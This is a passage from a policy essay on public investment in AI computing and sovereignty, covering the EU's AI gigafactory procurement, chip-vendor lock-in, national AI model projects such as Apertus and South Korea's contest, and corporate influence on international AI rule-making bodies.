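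Under the call, public bodies get as much time on the machine as their money buys at the price in the winning bid, not a fixed share. If that price only covered costs, €1.36 billion would buy 23% of the capacity over five years. If the private partners added a 20% margin, it would buy 19%. A share based on construction costs would have been 34%. On a site with 100,000 chips, the gap between 19% and 34% is about 15,000 chips, more than half as many as JUPITER has.

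EuroHPC tells bidders to offer the discounts that large, long-term customers usually get, and it scores bids partly on price. This could push the public share back up, but companies may feel little pressure to cut prices because there are seven places and perhaps few more than seven serious bids.

Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou fairly call the EU "a minority tenant" in these facilities, though being a minority tenant can still be a good deal. At cost price, €1.36 billion would buy about the same amount of computing in a smaller machine that the public owned outright. The partnership's advantage is that a public user might occasionally get a large part of a very large machine, which is useful for training a big model. However, the operator only has to provide such a block on a "best-efforts basis", so the machine could be full of commercial work when a public laboratory needs it.

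The public is buying computing time rather than shares, so it gets no votes in the company that runs the site. Each site will instead have a Public Governance Body, which must approve major changes to the site's ownership, finances or purpose, as well as access for foreign users who raise security concerns. These powers would let officials block a takeover, but not reserve more time for universities. Shares might not have helped much, since the French state owned a third of Cloudwatt and still could not find it customers.

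### What foreign companies may do

The call is open to companies from a long list of countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India, but not China. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) describes this as a way to attract capital. Companies from these countries cannot coordinate a bid, because the coordinator must be based in the EU, under European control, and actually in charge of the project. The test of control covers vetoes and commercial or financial ties as well as shareholdings.

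A second body, the hosting entity, runs the site. It must be established in an EU country, but the regulation's definition sets no ownership requirement, so a European subsidiary of an American company could qualify under the definition alone. Its bid would probably score badly, though, because bidders must also show that foreign laws cannot give anyone access to the site's data.

A hyperscaler's most valuable opportunity is to become an anchor customer, a large buyer whose long contract helps the site raise money. The call names hyperscalers as possible anchor customers, whose services "may not be subject to" the site's sovereignty conditions. An American company could therefore rent a large part of a European gigafactory and sell cloud services from it on its own terms, though it would still have to follow the site's rules on screening users.

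Suppose the public buys 20% of a site's capacity, one hyperscaler buys 60%, and European firms buy the rest. The operator could survive losing its public customer, but losing the hyperscaler would probably ruin it. When the two disagree, for example over which chip to use in the next upgrade, the operator has a strong reason to side with the hyperscaler, even if the hyperscaler has no vote and has never made a threat.

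EuroHPC anticipated part of this problem. Bidders must explain how they would cope with depending on a few customers and present a "time-bound" plan to bring in more European customers, though each bidder proposes its own timetable.

Nobody has shown that a hyperscaler asked for the anchor-customer clause. A simpler explanation is that the public is paying less than a quarter of the total and someone has to pay the rest. Open Future points out that European data-centre operators already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts recover the investment faster. European AI companies had also lobbied for protection. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 of them, told EuroHPC's board in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) that the sites should keep Europe from depending solely on foreign providers.

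### From frontier models to industrial use

In September 2026, while the call was open, the Commission changed its stated purpose for the computing power. Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special adviser on industrial AI, argued that Europe should put less effort into competing with the United States and China on frontier models and more into using AI in its own industries. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that von der Leyen made the same argument in her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September. She still wanted Europe to have its own computing capacity, mainly for national security.

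Snabe also has a senior post at Siemens, which sells industrial software and automation and would benefit from such a policy. Ströbele Romero calls him the company's chief executive, but he is better known as the chair of its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives.

There is a good case for the change, whoever proposed it. Even if the EU and its partners built all seven sites to their minimum full size, they would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s between them. The first phase would provide the equivalent of 220,000, split among the seven sites, in about 2028. The American company xAI put 200,000 AI chips into a single data centre in Memphis, which Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou say took 122 days to build. A European laboratory with a fraction of one gigafactory would be trying to catch up with companies already far ahead and still building.

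Demand is also doubtful. Anushka Mittal, an expert at the roundtable behind Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou's essay, questioned whether many European start-ups want to develop general-purpose models. Von der Leyen argued that companies that use AI well may gain more than those that invent it, and that European industry has high-quality data for building specialised models. For example, a model that finds faults in turbine blades depends far more on good records of turbine blades than on 100,000 chips.

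The main objection is that specialised models usually start from a general one that someone else trained. If the best general models are foreign, a factory may still lose access to them overnight, as European users of one American model did in June 2026. Europe would then have the computers but might lack a good enough model to run on them.

It is hard to call this change capture. Siemens is not an incumbent in cloud computing or AI chips, the markets that the gigafactories are meant to change, and the cost of the frontier race would explain the new policy even without Snabe's involvement. EuroHPC had also moved in this direction before the speech. The July call sets aside 40% of the public's initial computing time at large sites, and 50% at medium ones, for ready-made AI services aimed mostly at public administrations and small firms. These services may use open or commercial models, and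 the description doesn't require the models to be European. But Snabe has an obvious conflict of interest, because he advises on industrial AI while helping to lead an industrial AI company, and the Commission could better defend the change if it published the analysis behind it.

### Public ownership and corporate donations

The EU already has another model of public compute, in which the public owns the machine. EuroHPC buys its largest supercomputers, and a research centre in the host country runs them. Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU can pay up to half the purchase price and up to half the running costs, and it gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. Governments' votes on a machine also depend on what they contribute. Researchers apply for time and generally use it free, while commercial users pay and can have at most a fifth of the EU's share.

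On these terms, the EU could contribute up to €3 billion to the illustrative €6 billion site and receive half of the computing time. This would be far better for public users, but the EU would pay more than four times as much as under the gigafactory rule. Three such sites would cost it €9 billion, nearly twice what it hopes to spend on all seven gigafactories.

EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, a public supercomputer, was fifth in the world ranking in November 2026, and that a second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, will arrive in France in 2027. That ranking leaves out many of the AI companies' own computers because their owners don't submit results. AI researchers also have to share the EuroHPC machines with climate scientists and physicists.

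The United States tried a cheaper method. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics the computing power, data and tools that only large companies could afford. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later without that money. Federal supercomputers supplied some of the capacity, and companies supplied the rest. Nvidia promised $30 million in technology and support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

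Donations like these let the pilot start quickly and gave researchers computing time they would not otherwise have had. But $50 million is about 2% of what the task force had requested, and a credit is worth much less to the public than a machine. Once a researcher has spent the credit, nothing is left except software written for the donor's cloud. The researcher will probably request money for the same cloud in the next grant proposal, since moving would mean redoing some of the work. The donor also decides how much to give and when to stop.

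The gifts are a cheap way for companies to win future customers, though a company with that motive can also be generous. They become capture only if the donors go on to change what the resource is for. The risk of capture would be greater if Congress treated the gifts as a reason not to fund the full project, because a pilot that depends on its suppliers' goodwill has little power to bargain with them.

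### Nvidia and CUDA

Public ownership does not prevent dependence on a chipmaker. JUPITER is publicly owned but runs on Nvidia chips. The gigafactories will also need foreign chips, and the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply them, according to DW.

Nvidia's position depends on software as well as hardware. Its chips were originally for computer graphics. In 2007 it released CUDA, a system that lets programmers use them for other calculations, and it has since added libraries of fast, well-tested code for the operations that neural networks need most. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries. Inventors of new techniques usually write the fast version for Nvidia's chips first, because most people have those chips, and this gives the next buyer another reason to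 choose Nvidia.

How hard it is to switch from Nvidia's chips depends on how the software was written. An ordinary PyTorch program may run on AMD's chips with few changes, because AMD has written its own versions of the libraries PyTorch relies on. Code written directly for CUDA has to be translated. AMD's tools do much of this automatically, and AI coding tools have made the rest easier. The slow part comes afterwards, when engineers have to tune the translated code for speed, make thousands of chips exchange data without holding each other up, and check that a model still trains properly when the new chips round numbers slightly differently. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects many large clusters, so a buyer may have to replace that too.

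Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so a company with enough engineers can do without CUDA. A university group with two programmers would find this much harder. Nvidia has also deliberately made CUDA programs harder to translate for other companies' chips. Its licence forbids users to decompile CUDA's output for that purpose.

A public buyer can do some of this work for its users. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has used AMD chips since it opened, and Alice Recoque will use them as well. LUMI's support staff help researchers move their code, and each program they move makes the next purchase more competitive. This improves the EU's bargaining position on price, but it does not protect the EU from an American export ban, because AMD is also American. SiPearl's Rhea, the European processor planned for part of JUPITER, is a general-purpose chip and cannot replace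 an AI accelerator.

The gigafactory call treats chipmakers fairly evenly on paper. To compare different chips, EuroHPC calculates a speed for each of several number formats:

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

Here C is how fast the chip can calculate and M is how fast its memory can supply it with data. A chip that is strong on one and weak on the other gets a low score. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average across the formats and divides it by the H100's result. The formula does not include software, so a rival's chip gets full credit for its hardware even if its libraries are poor. But bidders must also report how fast their systems train and run real models, and Nvidia's better-tuned software is likely to help there.

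Those tests of real performance are worth up to 15 of the 100 technical points. Supply-chain security is worth up to 8, which cover delivery times, export controls and price changes as well as the risk of lock-in. A bidder that cared only about its score would have more to gain from the fastest system than from a second supplier.

Nvidia also has financial ties to some likely bidders. In autumn 2025 it agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia and joined a funding round for Nscale, both members of the Nordic-Baltic group. Its stake in Nokia is only about 3%, far too small for control, and Nokia is to supply the project's network. But these investments give the group another reason to buy from Nvidia.

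EuroHPC expects each site to run European cloud and AI software by the fourth year after opening, but only encourages the use of European chips. Public payments last five years, so a site that switched at the end of the fourth year would run European software for only the last year of the public contract. That software could still depend on CUDA.

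## National AI models

Governments increasingly want national AI models, which are models that a state commissions, funds or endorses as its own. How much control they get varies widely, and paying for the computing does not guarantee control of the model. For example, a company can train its own model on a public supercomputer, and a public laboratory can train one on American chips and give it away.

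### The parts of a model

A state can hold or lose control over each of these:

- the training data, meaning the text, images and sound that a model learns from;
- the design, including the training method;
- the weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model;
- the computing used for training;
- the hosting, meaning the servers that run the model for its users;
- later updates.

If a supplier leaves, the weights matter most. A ministry that has a copy of them, and the right to use it, can run the model on any suitable server for as long as it likes. With only a hosting contract, it loses access to the model when the contract ends. But a copy goes out of date, so the ministry also needs someone who can train the next version. The training data matter mainly for inspection, because without them outsiders can test how a model behaves but will struggle to find out why, or whether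 it learned from pirated books.

The table shows who controls each part in four arrangements. It leaves out a French and German plan with the companies Mistral and SAP. That plan left most of its terms to a later contract.

| | Apertus (Switzerland) | OpenEuroLLM (EU) | South Korea's contest | OpenAI for Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public team, published | Consortium, to be published | Each company | OpenAI |
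| Design | Public team | Consortium | Each company | OpenAI |
| Weights | Free to all | To be free to all | Each company, with open release expected | OpenAI |
| Computing | Public, Nvidia chips | Public supercomputers | Nvidia chips funded by the state | OpenAI and its suppliers |
| Hosting | Anyone | Anyone | The company or its customers | OpenAI or a partner |
| Updates | Public team | Consortium, until 2028 | Each company | OpenAI |

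### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus comes closest to full public control. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). About 40% of the data was not in English.

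The Apertus team was unusually strict about data. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. The team applied the restrictions in place in January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years as well. If a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, the team also removed its articles from a 2015 copy. To keep the model from learning to reproduce whole passages exactly, the team used the Goldfish objective, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the scoring. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented Apertus from reciting texts, even those repeated 128 times in training.

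The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild the training data. If ETH Zurich abandoned the project, another laboratory could continue it, provided it had enough chips. The Swiss team used more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and, according to *Compliant by design*, a publication of the Swiss engineering academy SATW, was lucky to have bought them before the United States restricted exports. The training code also builds on an Nvidia program.

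Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported more than four million downloads of Apertus after a year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same model many times. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived versions. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes one deployment, a translation service that a local company, Artificialy, built for the canton of Ticino from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The canton can translate migration files without sending them to a commercial provider.

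Apertus is well behind the best American models in quality, though. Artificialy's head of language processing, Federico Magnolfi, estimated that the first version was about two years behind them when it came out. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering residents' questions but had not used it in any client project. Liip found version 1.5, released in July 2026, more useful but still too likely to give answers its sources did not support.

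The researchers set the criteria for Apertus themselves, and they wanted an open foundation that others could adapt. The project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", ETH Zurich's Imanol Schlag said in CSCS's announcement of version 1.5 (2026). SATW adds that it trains students who would otherwise rarely get to work on a modern model. The universities therefore benefit even if few people use Apertus. Commercial vendors would benefit too, because they would keep their customers, but nobody has suggested that they held the project back. The drawback of academic control is that a ministry that needs a better office assistant has no contract to enforce.

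### OpenEuroLLM and its chipmaker

Twenty universities, companies and computing centres work on OpenEuroLLM. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory, co-leads it, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI for $665 million in 2024, before the project began. Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap* puts the budget for building the models at €37.4 million, while It's FOSS puts it at €52 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what AMD paid for Silo AI, though the project also gets time on public supercomputers.

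The EU and the consortium set the criteria for the models. According to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, the models must cover all the EU's official languages and comply with the AI Act, and the consortium is to publish both the models and its data.

AMD is trying to win customers from Nvidia, so it would gain if Europe's open models ran well on its chips. In 2025 the consortium received a year's computing time on LUMI, which uses AMD chips. In a statement from OpenEuroLLM (2025), Silo AI's chief executive, Peter Sarlin, welcomed this partly because AMD's technology added diversity to Europe's infrastructure. It does add diversity, though AMD also benefits. But LUMI is one of Europe's largest public machines, and the consortium would probably have wanted time on it even if AMD didn't own Silo AI. There would be more reason for suspicion if the consortium had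 turned down a better offer on an Nvidia machine.

If AMD withdrew, the other partners would keep everything already published but lose some of their most experienced engineers. Hajič expected the first versions of the models by mid-2026 and the final ones by 2028, according to All Global News' *Open Source LLMs and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, so it is too early to judge the project by how many people use them. Even if few people do, the partners will have received their grants and AMD will have gained experience.

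### South Korea and "from scratch"

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest for companies to develop a national AI model in June 2025, chose five teams and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry provides chips and data, and a series of evaluations reduces the field to two teams.

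The contest rules required a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to the main training, rather than adjusting a foreign model. In January 2026 this rule eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's largest web portal. Its model used an encoder, a component that turns images and sound into numbers a language model can process, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's briefing, shows that officials objected because Naver had left the encoder's weights exactly as Alibaba had trained them, not because the encoder came from outside. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already closed.

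Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that the ministry was asking the wrong question, because a country needs the right and the ability to modify a model and run it independently, no matter who trained each part. This is persuasive if the concern is Alibaba cutting off access, since Alibaba cannot disable a file that Naver already has, but less so if the concern is a hidden flaw, since Naver could not inspect the encoder's training data. The ministry also wanted Korean engineers to learn by doing the training themselves, instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

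In Ukraine, by contrast, the telecoms company Kyivstar is paying for a national model based on Google's Gemma and will hand it to the state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. It would fail the Korean test, but Ukraine would own a working model at no cost to the public budget so far.

### How the top scorer lost

The ministry also eliminated a second team, NC AI, in January because its benchmark results were too low. It had planned to drop only one team, so it held an extra selection round, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026).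 According to the ministry, no model from outside the United States and China scored higher than Motif's.

The index was worth 25 of the evaluation's 100 points. Other benchmarks counted for 15, experts' scores for 35 and users' scores for 25. Motif complained that the ministry's formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four. Dividing each score by four gives this result, 11.75 points against 7.75. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, the lead would have been 8.5. The gap between the first and last teams was only 4 points across all the benchmarks, 2.4 in the experts' scores and 5 in the users' scores, so a team could win on benchmarks and still lose overall.

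The ministry said Motif had done worse on usability and practical application. These criteria favour companies that already have customers. Officials praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's integration with the web portal Daum (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). A small research company would struggle to match these however good its model was. Motif also asked whether users had known whose model they were testing. That knowledge could have helped the famous brands.

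The ministry said it had agreed the criteria with the participating companies and was discussing the next round's criteria with the remaining three. Consulting contestants is sensible because they know where a test is unfair, but large companies can also use the consultation to favour their own strengths. There is no published evidence that they did. Practical use was a stated aim of the contest, Upstage is itself a start-up, and the first company to break the independence rule was one of the country's biggest technology firms. Naver later beat an SK Telecom group to a separate state project for a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times (2026). Incumbents seem unlikely to have captured a contest in which they fared so unevenly. The ministry could still remove much of the suspicion by publishing each team's scores.

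### Korea's second attempt

By autumn the 95% target looked out of reach. The ministry kept the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, but its purpose shifted towards models for industry and public services. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the field had changed. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a turning point. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

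A separate programme for a frontier model is to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, which private investors must match. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 Nvidia chips, so more than four-fifths of the public budget for a sovereign model would be spent on one American company's hardware. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said competing with the American companies on equal terms was unrealistic and set a goal of coming close to the best Chinese models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). The state would receive shares for its money, so it would still own a stake if a partner left, though owning a stake in Cloudwatt did France little good.

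The state keeps less under the existing contest. The ministry expects teams to release their work openly, so others could keep using the models, but the companies employ the engineers and own the plans for the next version. Each remaining team can use about 1,000 Nvidia chips for half a year, support worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Even a company that found no customers would have gained trained staff at public expense.

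The government is also creating demand for domestic models. It plans a free AI service for all citizens and will require bidders to use domestic models for at least 80% of it, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*. Bids with a higher domestic share score better.

### Leaving the model to a vendor

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own territory and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. In the first project, the Emirati company G42 would build a site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

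A government can negotiate where a national ChatGPT service keeps its data and what the service must be able to do, but OpenAI keeps the weights of the underlying models and decides when to replace them. If OpenAI left, the country might still have a data centre, which it could use for other models if its contracts and American export rules allowed. Even if few citizens used the service, OpenAI could benefit from the extra computing capacity.

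SAP, Germany's largest software company, has signed up to both an American and a European version of this arrangement. In September 2025 it announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public bodies that would run on an SAP subsidiary's cloud, using Microsoft's technology. Two months later it joined the French and German governments and Mistral, a French AI company, in a plan for "sovereign AI" in public administration. They wanted to add AI to the software that ministries use for accounts and purchasing, and to build assistants for civil servants and citizens. A board chaired by ministers would steer the work, according to the German digital ministry's press release, *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (BMDS, 2025). The partners were to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 and introduce the first uses between 2026 and 2030.

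Ministers would have more say over the criteria under this plan than under OpenAI's programme. But SAP is the incumbent in this kind of software, so a project meant to reduce dependence on American companies could increase dependence on a German one. Other European providers can take part, but they would probably have to connect their products to SAP's. In *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, Blankertz (2025) reports that both governments promised to prefer the partnership's products to American ones, and asks whether European companies would behave any differently from American companies if they had the same freedom.

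The announcement did not mention weights or exit terms. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the governments could probably keep using those models if Mistral left. SAP would be much harder to replace, because the assistants would depend on its accounting system. SAP would also keep selling that system even if civil servants ignored the assistants.

### Whether independence means worse services

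Publicly built models trail the best commercial ones, so insisting on them may give citizens worse services. Some of the lag comes from the principles behind Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that being truly open rules out some data, which affects performance. Even a good domestic model may not keep its users. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to switch to a frontier model as soon as the country has one.

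Suppose a city's chatbot answers a million questions a year, and a commercial model gets 2% of them wrong while a public model gets 5% wrong. Using the public model for everything would give residents 30,000 more wrong answers a year, some of them about benefits or visas. That is a lot of errors to accept for independence from the commercial provider if its service never stops.

The city could instead send 10% of questions to the public model and the rest to the commercial one. This would add only 3,000 wrong answers, and it would keep the public model in working order and test it on real traffic before the city had to rely on it. If the commercial supplier cut the city off for three months, the public model could answer about 237,500 of the 250,000 questions correctly, but the city would have to pay for enough spare servers to carry the full load.

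A cheaper backup would be to download an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can copy, from a Chinese, American or French company. Most national projects already start from such models, and they depended heavily on a few suppliers at the end of 2025, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. A downloaded model is probably better than Apertus at most tasks, and nobody can take it back. The case for building a public model therefore has to rest on what a download doesn't provide, such as a domestic team that could train a successor, though perhaps a mediocre one, if the suppliers stopped publishing weights.

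The other advantage of openness is that testers can inspect more of the model. If a benefits office's model treated applicants with foreign names worse, testers could detect this even if the model were closed. With Apertus, they could also search the training text for a likely source and compare earlier versions to see when the bias appeared. Openness does not prevent such faults, and Swissinfo has reported biases in Apertus itself.

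Filer and Turrini (2025), in *Europe's digital sovereignty crossroads*, argue that governments should treat control as a means to resilience (the capacity to absorb shocks) and accept some dependence on foreign technology. On that view, the risk of worse services is a strong objection to requiring people to use a national model but a fairly weak objection to funding one. Ticino chose Apertus because it suited the work. Korea's 80% rule will be harder to defend if the domestic models are noticeably worse, because citizens who use the free service will get a worse service.

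## International AI institutions

A South Korean vice minister called it unrealistic to compete with the leading American AI companies on equal terms, and most countries have less money and fewer engineers than South Korea. Some governments therefore want to work on AI together through international bodies. Such a body can do four jobs, each of which depends on AI companies for something different.

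| Job | What the body needs from companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Knowledge | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Set rules | Consent | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| Test models | Access | The network of government AI institutes |
| Build technology | Equipment | Proposals for a "CERN for AI" |

A company can influence any of these bodies without joining it, by holding back what the body needs. Knowledge is the easiest thing to get elsewhere, since academics can study any model on sale. A body with enough money can usually buy equipment from another supplier. But only the developer can give testers access to an unreleased model or agree to follow a voluntary rule, and it can refuse unless a law compels it.

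### Company staff in shipping delegations

Two older bodies have records to examine. The first is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. As Prehn (2025) explains in a thesis on the agency, a majority of its member states can adopt a binding rule, which states can then enforce even against the ships of countries that voted no. The IMO can therefore act without any shipping company's consent, but it needs governments' votes, and companies have joined governments' delegations.

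The think tank InfluenceMap studied delegate lists, submitted papers and outcomes from meetings of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Its report *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) reported that business interests partly represented 31% of the countries at what was then the latest meeting of the IMO's environmental committee. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) gave the count as 31 of 100 countries and added that Cosco, a Chinese shipping company, and Vale, a Brazilian mining company, regularly advised their countries' delegations.

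The count is a crude measure, because a delegation with one company adviser among ten officials counts the same as one led by a company. An IMO spokesperson told The Ecologist that each state's choice of delegates was "an internal domestic matter", and the agency's secretary-general rejected the report, according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests 'Corporate Capture' Report* (2017). But Transparency International found that company delegates could determine their government's position and faced no conflict-of-interest rules, while non-profit groups risked expulsion for criticising the agency.

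InfluenceMap considered its evidence of capture conclusive. Trade associations led by the International Chamber of Shipping had lobbied to delay any climate rules until 2023, and shipping had no emissions target. Capture explains later events less well. In April 2018 the members of the International Maritime Organization agreed to cut shipping's emissions by at least half by 2050. In October 2025 they voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year the adoption of a charge on emissions, even though the International Chamber of Shipping by then supported it. The United States had threatened the charge's supporters with port fees and visa restrictions. Shipowners probably slowed the work in 2017, but by 2025 a few powerful governments could stop it without them.

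### CERN and its suppliers

Companies sell equipment to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but have no part in governing it. Each member state has one vote on the laboratory's council and pays according to its national income.

CERN can treat companies as ordinary suppliers because it understands the technology it buys. For the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, three companies built the 1,232 main magnets to CERN's own design. CERN's engineers could check the work, and if one company had failed, CERN could have given the design to another.

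CERN was in a weaker position with ordinary office software, which it did not design. In 2019 Microsoft stopped treating the laboratory as an academic customer, and CERN's licence costs rose more than tenfold. Its member states' votes gave it no influence over the price. CERN had expected this and was already looking for replacements.

### Rules that need companies' consent

The Partnership on AI was an early attempt to set norms for AI companies without any power over them. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and civil society groups joined to work with them on good practice. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, writing that civil society's role was shrinking and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

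Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition, and many other members did not, so it might have left even if the Partnership on AI had changed companies' behaviour. The partnership's director told VentureBeat that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their practices. VentureBeat noted that the partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not check this claim. Because companies founded the partnership, its failure to restrain them is poor evidence that they later captured it. The partnership continued without Access Now, and in 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely.

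The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies that make models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but it reduces a company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment on drafts.

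The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also investigated the EU's AI standards committee, JTC 21, examined this process with the German group LobbyControl. *Coded for Privileged Access*, their April 2025 investigation, found that model makers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs drafting the code. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to participants, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could not speak from the floor. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

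According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission denied that technology companies had more access. Google had complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but a company that can talk to the drafters in small meetings doesn't need a majority in the large ones to influence them.

The campaigners also reported that the second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which companies had to assess, and additional ones, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft sent governments confidential papers arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group. The third draft moved it there. It also softened the copyright rules. For example, a duty to check datasets from other suppliers became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain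 adequate information".

This is much better evidence than anyone has published about Gaia-X, because it includes both the companies' request and the changed draft, but the draft may have changed for other reasons. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters said that a model's maker cannot foresee every use, so the companies that build products on the model should answer for violations of people's rights. That is a reasonable argument. The American government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the code.

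The change only partly survived. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers to list further risks that might be systemic, but it still leaves violations of fundamental rights off the list that every developer must assess. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told the IAPP that lawmakers had secured important protections for rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions". The outcome looks like a compromise in which model providers had better access to the drafters.

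The companies' main advantage was that they could refuse to sign. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them, so the drafters wanted to offer them enough to make them sign. Meta refused anyway, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. When the final text came out, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to model makers as "aligned with their needs", according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network.

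Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have since complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped run the code's drafting process, including Wavestone, which had won an award as a Microsoft partner, and Intellera, part of Accenture. Their work reportedly included summarising participants' written comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters noticed. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament alleged that the code exempts companies from recording some energy use that the AI Act requires them to record (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

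### Protocols that companies gave away

AI companies also write shared technical standards themselves. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI models use outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

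The largest members, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pay for seats on the governing board, which controls the budget and decides which projects to admit. Each project's maintainers make its technical decisions. Anthropic gave up formal ownership of its protocol, much as Xerox did with Ethernet. This reassures rivals that Anthropic won't start charging for the protocol. Anyone may copy it and develop a separate version, although that version is of little use if nobody else adopts it.

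The foundation can hardly be captured in the sense used for public projects, because companies set it up to look after their own products. The later risk is that a government or standards body that wants a common rule for AI agents may adopt the protocol every large company already uses. Its experts would then be correcting a finished design. Microsoft benefited from this when its document format went to ISO. However, the protocol has been open to competitors from early on, and several sit on the board, so it is less tied to one company's product than Microsoft's format was.

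### The UN panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI only assesses evidence, so it doesn't need companies to agree to anything. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up the panel with 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report. The secretary-general proposed the members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

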